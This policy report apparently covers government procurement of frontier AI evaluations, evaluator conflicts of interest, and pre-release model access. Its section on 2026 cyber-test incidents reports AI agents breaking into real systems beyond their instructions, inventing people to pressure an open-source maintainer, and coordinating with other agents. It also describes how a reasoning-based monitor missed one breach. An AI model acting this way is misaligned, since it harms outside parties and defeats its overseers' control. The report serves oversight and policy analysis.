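Apollo Research began as a project under the legal umbrella of Rethink Priorities, which later became AISI's second-largest supplier. At its launch, Apollo estimated that it needed another $1.4 million for its first year. Open Philanthropy then gave Apollo $1,535,480 in June 2023, according to the funder's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, and later added $2,178,700 for general support.

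In January 2026 Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round, whose size the company didn't disclose. Charities still pay for some of Apollo's policy work and research.

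Apollo said it would keep evaluating models for frontier AI companies and wanted to sell them tools for monitoring AI agents, which supports the view that private demand was driving the market. But Apollo had just raised money, so it had good reason to describe its market as growing. It reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put its mission before other considerations. One of these seats is for when the board expands.

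Four months later, Apollo Research wrote in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that evaluations had become its second priority, behind research into how future models might come to deceive people. It argued that tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. A government that relies on an evaluator without being a major customer has little influence over such a decision.

#### Faculty and Accenture

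Faculty was AISI's first large supplier and is now part of Accenture, a global consultancy. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture to provide evaluators who work inside Anthropic, with Faculty in charge. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

If Anthropic spends its share evenly, it will spend $200 million a year, or roughly £150 million. AISI's entire budget is £66 million, and its two known contracts with Faculty total £1.35 million. If Faculty received even a small part of Anthropic's money, AISI would become a minor customer. Faculty might then move its best people to the Anthropic project, and AISI would have to pay more to get them back or hire someone else.

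The $1 billion figure is an expectation, not the value of a contract. It covers "building capacity", which could include training, computing and staff at Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in showing that it takes outside scrutiny seriously, and Accenture has an interest in advertising a new line of business.

Accenture has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledged that it would be better for a shared pool or governments to fund evaluators, but said it would pay them directly because neither system exists yet.

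### Suppliers that work for several governments

The table shows suppliers with more than one important kind of customer. A dash means no known relationship, though one may exist.

| Supplier | UK | EU | US government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Review of AISI's methods | CBRN | – | – |
| SecureBio | – | CBRN | CAISI contract | Anthropic |
| FAR.AI | Works with AISI | CBRN, manipulation | Consortium member | Red teaming of GPT-5 |
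| Capgemini | AISI business partner | Cyber offence | – | – |
| METR | – | Loss of control | – | Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon |
| Faculty | Safeguards | – | – | Anthropic |
| Irregular | Cyber, safeguards | – | – | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta |

Some of these relationships are not purchases. In its newsletter, *From Discovery to Deployment*, FAR.AI mentions its work with AISI and an American government AI safety consortium but does not say whether either pays it.

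Governments that share a supplier may not be able to share its tests. AISI usually owns what its suppliers create, and the Commission wants its new tests to be private. SecureBio can use its existing virology test for several customers, but it may have to write new questions for each of them, in which case the governments pay separately for similar work.

When a company releases a powerful new model, the UK, the EU and the US may also want the same supplier's biologists to test it in the same week. The supplier may not have enough biologists for all three contracts unless it can hire and train more. Governments could divide the tests between them, but only if they know that they are using the same supplier.

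### Working for the developer and its regulator

A harder problem arises when an evaluator works for an AI company and also advises the body that regulates it. The AI Office hired METR to help with loss-of-control risks, for example, while Anthropic gives METR access to the company's internal tools. SecureBio works for both on biological risks. FAR.AI says in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* that it tests models for developers before release, publishes safety rankings of models and advises governments.

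Suppose a small evaluator earns €200,000 a year from the AI Office and €1 million from a developer, and it finds a weakness that could lead to a large fine for the developer. Even if nobody asks it to hide the result, the evaluator may choose a milder description or decide that the finding needs another month of checks.

An evaluator that works for both the AI Office and a developer might also help the developer unintentionally. An employee who has written secret test questions for the office knows which subjects they cover. If that employee later advises the developer on what to fix, the model may do better on the office's test without becoming safer in general. And if the evaluator has already told the developer that a model is safe, it will be reluctant to tell the regulator that it missed something.

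An evaluator that sells tests also has a conflict of interest when it helps a regulator set standards, and could recommend more testing than necessary. This is a realistic concern because the AI Office's contractors help to choose risk thresholds and write a standard procedure for assessments.

The main argument for letting evaluators also work for AI companies is that it gives them skill and access that governments need. A team that tests unreleased models every month knows which methods still work, while one that sees only public models may have outdated knowledge. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that deep access can narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company know about its systems. Government contracts are also too small to keep many specialist teams busy, so a ban on company work could leave the AI Office with independent advisers who have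 little recent experience.

This is a good argument for letting evaluators work with developers, but it doesn't show that developers have to pay them, or that the same people should serve both sides. FAR.AI found that Gemini would promote mass violence, probably by testing a public version, which suggests that outsiders can find serious problems without an inside role.

#### Rules on money

Evaluators disagree about how to stay independent. According to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI limits income from for-profit AI developers, and from charities acting on their behalf, to 10% of its total revenue. It charges companies market rates where practical, so that donors don't subsidise them, and offers public bodies discounts or free work.

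The 10% limit is looser than it looks because it is based on revenue, which can be much higher than spending in a year when a non-profit receives large grants for future work. Impala lists total revenue of $24.3 million for FAR.AI. Ten percent of that is $2.43 million, or 34% of its $7.1 million operating budget. A limit based on yearly spending would be stricter and steadier.

Apollo Research generally wants customers to pay a fair market price and refuses any payment that depends on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It also turns down separate grants and investments from organisations whose models it evaluates, and bars staff from working on evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

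These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator can still depend on a customer that pays a fair price and never mentions the results. Apollo also received a grant from the AI Safety Fund. It may not count this as a grant from the companies, because the money came through a fund, so the effect of the rules depends heavily on how such grants are defined.

Anthropic's standard is that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole could probably lose Anthropic's business without much trouble. Faculty, whose staff will write the findings, may not be able to if Anthropic becomes its biggest customer.

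#### Rules on information

FAR.AI insists on the right to publish insights that don't reveal confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It may hold back a finding to prevent harm, for example until a company has fixed a flaw, but not to protect a company from its competitors. But it also signs non-disclosure agreements and often can't comment publicly on its tests of unreleased models.

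METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can similarly require it to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

What an evaluator may report in private matters more to a regulator. A strict confidentiality agreement could stop a supplier from telling the AI Office about a dangerous flaw it learned of while working for a developer. FAR.AI says it may go to oversight bodies "when warranted", which leaves room for such a report. The AI Office could ask its contractors to keep the right to report such flaws in all their agreements with AI companies.

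Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* calls for a code of conduct for the whole profession. A common code would make it harder for a developer to pick the evaluator with the weakest rules. It could require evaluators to name their customers, use separate teams for a developer and its regulator, and wait a year or two before checking a model family they have tested for its developer.

The waiting period is the hardest of these to apply in a field with so few specialists. A strict rule would stop Irregular, for example, from checking most of the leading American models for a government. Publishing a list of customers would be much easier, and it would let the AI Office give a sensitive evaluation to a supplier that doesn't work for the model's developer.

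## Incidents during cyber tests in 2026

A mistake by a shared supplier can affect all its customers. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cyber tests involving Irregular. AISI also had a serious incident in a test it ran itself.

| Disclosed by | Internet access | Who or what the models reached | Made public |
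|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | By mistake | Several organisations' systems, in four incidents | 30 July and September |
| OpenAI | By mistake | A website | By early August |
| Meta | By mistake | An outside company's service | Early August |
| Google | By mistake | Three companies' systems | 18 September |
| AISI | On purpose | An open-source project and real people | 4 August |

### What went wrong in Irregular's tests

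Anthropic started looking for problems in its own tests after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That escape did not involve Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had used a live internet connection to get into real systems, although their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access. One model obtained several hundred rows of a company's data. Another published harmful code, which ran on 15 outside systems.

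Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and said that neither company had known about it. Both could have checked the connections beforehand or watched the logs during the tests. Each probably assumed the other had made sure the environment was sealed.

OpenAI and Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta did so in a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Irregular called the three companies' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

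In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. In September it put more blame on the models, which had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had taken reckless steps to finish the task. When researchers replayed parts of one run with clearer evidence that the surroundings were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented all the incidents. A buyer can hold a contractor responsible for isolation, but can't rely on the model to stop if isolation fails.

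Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. At least one of the supplier's tests therefore had an open connection about six months before anyone noticed. Constantin dates the incidents to May, which matches Google's account but not Anthropic's.

### What Irregular told its customers and the public

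Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July, which would have been within days. On 30 July Irregular said it was still investigating, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A week later The Record asked whether the problem had affected other clients, and Irregular declined to "go into further details". It publicly confirmed that Google's case was part of the same issue only after Google disclosed it in September.

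Irregular says it already knew about Google's case when it declined to answer. It may have owed Google confidentiality, but it could have said that there was another case without naming the customer. AISI had reason to want this information because it had hired Irregular in 2024 and published research with it in early 2026. It is unclear whether Irregular privately told AISI more than it told reporters, or whether any of AISI's own tests had the same fault.

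### AISI's own incident

AISI deliberately gave its models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that it compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

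In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

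Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The remaining nine runs must therefore have been Mythos 5's. It had 43 runs in all, so its share was

9 ÷ 43 ≈ 21%.

The share for GPT-5.6 Sol was 1 in 35, or 3%, and the other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. The numbers are small and the conditions were unusual, so the results are weak evidence of how often these models would misbehave elsewhere. But they suggest that a test setup that is safe with one model can be dangerous with another. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough.

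In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. AISI had also failed to tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. It knew that models might break the rules, because on 21 July, four days before the unauthorised actions began, it had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran.

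According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' models. That is hard to believe in AISI's case, because GitHub, the code-sharing platform where much of the activity took place, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules, and AISI's own account is embarrassing for the institute.

### The pause and the changes

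AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it announced in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, had helped it make three changes:

- **Internet access:** staff must justify it for each test, and finer controls limit where agents can go.
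- **Monitoring:** AISI watches tests as they run and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- **Test design:** staff assume that a model may exceed its limits, and check that it can solve the task without doing so.

AISI called this the first phase of the work. The pause lasted about two months, the same length as some of its first supplier contracts. A similar pause in a contractor's work might leave a small firm paying idle specialists. Contracts should specify who bears that cost, or suppliers will have a reason to play down problems that could stop a test.

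The pressure to make tests realistic remains. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built. AISI will need harder ranges to tell the strongest models apart, and it may be tempted to make them more like the open internet.

### What the cases show about outsourcing

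Failures occurred in both private and government testing, so the cases do not show that either is safer. AISI found its problem in days, while the fault in Irregular's tests went unnoticed for months. But AISI was partly lucky, because its agent sent data through an anonymity network, which set off the alarm. Nobody has published how many comparable tests each organisation ran without trouble, so their failure rates can't be compared.

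The causes do point to a risk in outsourcing. AISI made a bad decision about its own test and could correct it alone. In the other case, Anthropic wrote instructions saying there was no internet access, Irregular provided the environment, and neither checked that the instructions matched the environment. A government that runs tests in-house still faces some of this risk if it buys the environment from someone else. AISI has bought cyber ranges from two firms, though it is unclear whether a contractor built either of the ranges in the July test.

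Investigators are also scarce. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. AISI wants METR to review AISI's incident too. METR also advises the AI Office on loss of control, so the office may benefit from what METR learns but would also be likely to miss what METR misses.

### Rules for contractors

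The UK's standard contract terms cover data security in general but not tests of AI agents. The best available template for rules on such tests comes from a developer, Anthropic. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it asks outside organisations to adopt a set of practices if they test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards.

#### Internet access

Under Anthropic's practices, tests run without internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every evaluation. Beforehand, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision. The tester also confirms that the task is solvable and gives the model its limits as instructions. For example, "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the second may be false.

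A government could copy most of this into its contracts, but should also name who is responsible for each check. The main drawback of a sealed test is that it may understate what a model can do, because real attackers have internet access. A contract could allow access to a short list of sites with the buyer's written approval.

Strict isolation makes sense even for a model that rarely misbehaves, because testers repeat cyber tests so often. If a model breaks the limits in one of every 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one breach in 2,000 independent runs is

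1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%.

Newer models may be safer, but not reliably. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. However, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than its earlier models.

#### Live monitoring

Anthropic checked whether its new monitoring systems would have caught its incidents. The systems that block actions as they happen reliably blocked them. A system that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on that reasoning and classified the environment as simulated. A contract should therefore require the supplier to monitor actions and network traffic as well as what the model writes, and to have someone available who can stop the test.

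#### Incident reporting

A supplier should have to report an incident within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours, to the buyer and to any outsiders affected. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's July report hadn't detected the break-ins themselves. If the government uses a similar test, the supplier should also have to report faults it discovers while working for another customer, though it wouldn't have to name that customer.

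Buyers should also require suppliers to keep their logs. Anthropic found the January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts. The UK's standard terms let the buyer order a supplier to erase government data, so a contract should state how long the supplier must keep test records.

#### Liability

It is unclear who will pay for the damage in the Irregular cases. Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer The Record's questions about possible legal action by the affected organisations or contact with the police.

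Existing UK terms limit what a supplier owes the government and give outsiders no rights under the contract. Suppose a government test causes £3 million of damage to an unrelated company, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to £1 million. The company might still sue, but it would first have to work out whether the supplier, the government or the model's developer was at fault. The contract could instead require one named party to compensate outsiders first and then recover the others' shares from them.

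Making suppliers insure against the full risk would favour large consultancies such as Capgemini, because a small non-profit may be unable to afford the premiums. The government could instead cover the risk when a supplier has followed the rules. It could also provide a secure environment and pay specialists only to design the tasks. The EU is already buying software for testing agents under Lot 6 of its tender, and could build isolation and monitoring into it for its other contractors to use.

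### Guidance since the incidents

In August, the NCSC published interim guidance on AI agents, citing recent incidents of "unsanctioned or unintended activity", according to *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026). The guidance recommends isolation, human oversight and tight access controls, and warns organisations not to rely on a model's built-in safety features. It is for anyone who builds or runs agents, so it does not cover how a government and its contractor should share responsibility.

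The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, is closer to what a buyer of evaluations needs because it deals specifically with cyber tests in which the tester has reduced a model's safeguards. It recommends planning for ways an agent could misuse its tools, giving the agent passwords and other credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

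In October, AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would work with industry on best practice but was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It could still set requirements for its own suppliers. DSIT awarded all 28 of AISI's known contracts before the summer of 2026, and the Commission wrote its tender a year earlier. It is unclear whether either has since changed its terms.

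New rules should cover more than cyber tests. In October, agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff during an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The evaluation involved another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents got no private data, but Epoch AI is one of the AI Office's contractors, so a break-in could have exposed work for the regulator.

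## Access to models before release

A government can pay for an excellent test and still learn little if it can't get the model in time or in the right form. In September 2026, AISI lost early access to new American models for several weeks, and its contracts with suppliers could not have prevented that.

### What testers need

Testers need a model early enough for the company to act on their results before release. Suppose a laboratory uplift study takes eight weeks and a company hands over its model two weeks before launch. The study will end six weeks after customers get the model. AISI can still warn ministers, but it will be too late for the company to fix any problems before release. Automated tests are much faster, which is a good reason to build them in advance.

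Testers may also need a version without safeguards. In July AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). To see why this matters, suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but its safeguards block 90% of attempts. A tester with the public version will measure a success rate of

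0.10 × 0.60 = 6%.

That is a fair estimate of what an ordinary customer could do in one attempt, but it badly understates what someone could do after stealing the model and removing its safeguards. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, has warned that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

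To answer some questions, testers need more than a version of the model without safeguards. A tester who suspects that a model has an ability it doesn't show in tests may want to retrain a copy or inspect the model's internal activity while it runs. Companies rarely let ordinary customers do either with their best models.

A test is still partly useful without early access. AISI can run Rethink Priorities' hacking tasks on the public version of a model, or save them for the next one. Studies with human participants are harder to postpone. At the £66 an hour estimated above for Prolific's largest contract, 200 participants for four hours would cost about £53,000, and AISI might waste part of that if a company withdrew its model a week before the study.

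### How Britain lost access and got it back

AISI tests models before release with their developers' agreement. This arrangement seems to have worked well until Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), it was the first Anthropic model AISI had been unable to test before release. Similar American organisations got access. Anthropic wrote at the launch that only a set of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to include more partners.

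On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats these three models as the ones affected.

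A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". This seems inconsistent with AISI's record of testing Anthropic's earlier models before release, unless US agencies had always finished first. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on 25 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

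On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and says the change covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered Reuters' questions, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

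AISI probably went without access for longer than the 17 days between the two press reports, from 24 September to 11 October. The gap is 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, and AISI would normally have started its tests before the launch. It is unclear when the White House made its request, when AISI next received an unreleased model, or whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

Reports also differ on how much choice the companies had. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" them to stop sharing models, while Politico and Reuters describe a request. A company can legally refuse a request, but it may not feel free to if it needs export permission and government contracts.

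The damage was probably limited for the models launched on 22 September, because AISI could presumably use the public versions like any other customer. But it lost the chance to find problems before launch, and perhaps access to versions without safeguards. It could do much less to test Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic didn't offer to the public.

The British government has not made access compulsory in response. In October Narayan planned to say that frontier companies couldn't be left to regulate themselves, and to announce changes to a cybersecurity bill. Those changes concern how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches, so they wouldn't help AISI get a model from an unwilling developer.

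### How the EU can demand a model

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in June that requests for access to models would become "mandatory" from August where necessary (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission had proposed delaying other parts of the AI Act, but not these powers (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, came into force on 10 August.

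The process starts with monitoring under Article 89, which lets the AI Office check whether providers comply with the Act and follow the Code of Practice. It also lets companies that build products on a model complain about the model's provider. Much of the work in the EU tender, such as briefings on new models and tests of public versions, is monitoring of this kind and needs no special access. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can vote by simple majority to alert the office to a risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

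If monitoring raises questions, the Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. Article 92 then allows an evaluation of the model itself if the information isn't enough to judge compliance or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards.

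#### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can choose them from the scientific panel, from a list it has drawn up after an open call, or through a procurement procedure. The tender's contractors could probably qualify through procurement, but they would still face a check on their independence.

The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the provider under evaluation, or with any other provider, during at least the previous 12 months. This could be a problem for METR, SecureBio and FAR.AI, which have all worked with frontier companies. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but the provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection is clearly right. The Commission must also consider whether it has hired the expert for evaluations before, so repeat business,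 which helped some of AISI's suppliers, may count against an expert here.

#### Getting the model

To get access, the Commission issues a decision that sets a deadline and specifies the technical means. It can ask for far more than the public interface, including:

- the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- access to the computers that run the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use
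- every level of access that the provider's own employees have, or more

The provider must not impose restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal how the Commission is using the model. This largely prevents the provider from learning the testers' secret questions.

#### What happens if a provider refuses

A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover, which would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 only 21 days apart, so a dispute over one model could easily continue after that model is no longer at the frontier.

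The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents without redactions but are not allowed to pass on what they learn, and neither they nor the provider can see the Commission's internal documents. One of these rules may well protect the secret tests that the Commission is buying through its tender, which would let it use a test as evidence without giving the provider the questions.

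Article 93 allows the Commission to require a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns about it. The Commission can also restrict sales of a model, or have it withdrawn or recalled. A provider may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings.

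### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office still prefers to begin with technical discussions with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

All uses of the powers reported by mid-October were requests for information. The first round went to more than 30 providers, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their agents broke into outside systems. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the first round. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’*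 (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the office's questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. An alert from the panel could justify an evaluation under Article 92. The Commission normally asks for documents before it asks for access to a model, so if no demands for access had been reported ten weeks after its powers began, that would not be strong evidence of timidity.

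Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If courts read the exemption broadly, the Commission's power would be weakest before release, when AISI's voluntary access is most useful.

The Commission could reasonably reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the agents reached real companies, though their developers hadn't intended them to. It could also reply that some of the models may already have been on the market. The Act clearly covers some events before release, since providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but this notification doesn't give the AI Office access to the model for testing.

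The EU AI Act applies only to models that a provider puts on the EU market. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so the AI Office may have had no right to demand access to it. A criminal who stole such a model could still use it to attack a European hospital.

### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic presented the first Mythos model in April 2026 as too dangerous for public use. By June it had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos. That month the US government made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The US later lifted the restrictions.

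On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was three months after Anthropic released the model to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) attributes the access gained by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Article 55 of the AI Act. This is probably wrong, because Article 55 sets out providers' duties on systemic risks, while the power to demand a model comes from Article 92. A Commission spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and mentioned no legal order, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The Commission's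 new powers were less than six weeks old by then and may have strengthened its position in the talks. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and its access doesn't mean that the tender's contractors can use the model.

| Model | Launch | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Testing by July, probably before launch | Access by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No access at launch | No access as of 11 September |

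Britain, which relied on voluntary cooperation, had access to Mythos 5 at least six weeks before the EU agency did. Neither had access to Mythos 5.1 when it launched. For both models, the US government's decisions seem to have affected access more than the difference between British and EU law did.

### Washington's prior claim

The US had started to influence access well before September. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that officials were deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models. The administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

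The US has reasonable grounds to review a model before foreign governments get it. A model that is very good at hacking could do serious damage if a copy leaked, and a few weeks' notice lets defenders fix weaknesses. But if US agencies go first, other governments may get only the time that remains before launch. If a company finishes a model four weeks before its planned release and the American review takes three, AISI has one week. During that week, it has to share the company's engineers with anyone else who needs a special version or has a technical question.

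American reviews also increase competition for shared suppliers such as SecureBio. Closer cooperation between governments would ease this, but the White House's request in September suggested a move away from cooperation.

### Does legal power make demand firmer?

The AI Act gives suppliers one kind of security, because the AI Office will need evidence about models for as long as the Act is in force, whereas a British government could change AISI's job or cut its budget much more easily. A non-profit deciding whether to hire biologists for several years therefore has some reason to prefer a customer with a legal duty to supervise the industry.

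Unlike the AI Office, AISI can't compel anyone, but it has awarded contracts worth more than three times as much as the office's tender. The law also doesn't guarantee that the office will order the large on-demand evaluations, which are the most expensive work in the tender. If discussions and document requests settle most cases, the contractors may run few of these evaluations.

Access also helps a regulator only if it is ready to test. If Capgemini's tests for the EU's cyber lot weren't ready in August, the AI Office would have had few tests to run on Mythos 5 had it ordered access that month. AISI already had cyber ranges, in-house specialists and working relationships with developers, so a few weeks of voluntary access were probably more useful to it than a legal right to the same model would have been to the AI Office.

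Voluntary access has an advantage over legally required access, even where the regulator is well prepared. A developer may give AISI an unfinished model because it wants help finding flaws, and AISI can't punish it for any it finds. The same developer would be more careful with the AI Office, which can fine it. It might provide only what the law requires, as late as the law allows, and have lawyers check every answer.

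The events of September showed the weakness of relying on goodwill. AISI had apparently done nothing to make Anthropic or OpenAI less willing to cooperate, but a third party asked the companies to stop, and AISI had no legal claim to access. The AI Office would have been in a stronger position with a model on sale in Europe, because refusing access could cost the company hundreds of millions of euros.

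Even so, the threat of a fine may not make a company comply if US law forbids it to. In June the US made Anthropic cut off foreign users. If the Commission had been able to demand access to Mythos 5 that month, Anthropic might have had to choose between breaking US law, paying a European fine and no longer selling the model in the EU, and it would probably have obeyed the US government.

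## Market estimates and competing proposals: should governments buy, build or certify?

European governments can choose how to organise their own testing, even though they can't control what Washington allows. They can buy it from outside firms, build their own teams, or certify independent evaluators who are paid by the AI companies. Forecasts of a huge market for AI assurance are shaky, and very little of the projected spending is for assessing frontier models, but people who want more public money for this work often start with those forecasts.

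### Britain's billion-pound industry

The most quoted British figures come from DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), which counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees and a gross value added (GVA) of £1.01 billion. GVA is roughly a firm's revenue minus what it pays other firms for goods and services. Frontier Economics carried out the study behind these figures before it became AISI's research partner, and summarises it in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. The contract for this study is probably one listed in Contracts Finder (2023), which was worth £159,725 and ran for less than four months from late November 2023.

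Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in AI assurance, and they produced £0.36 billion of the total. Another 225 develop AI, 182 are diversified firms, and 33 mainly use AI and check it in-house. The specialists' main customers are in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. When DSIT surveyed business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red teaming, so most of this industry's work is very different from AISI's.

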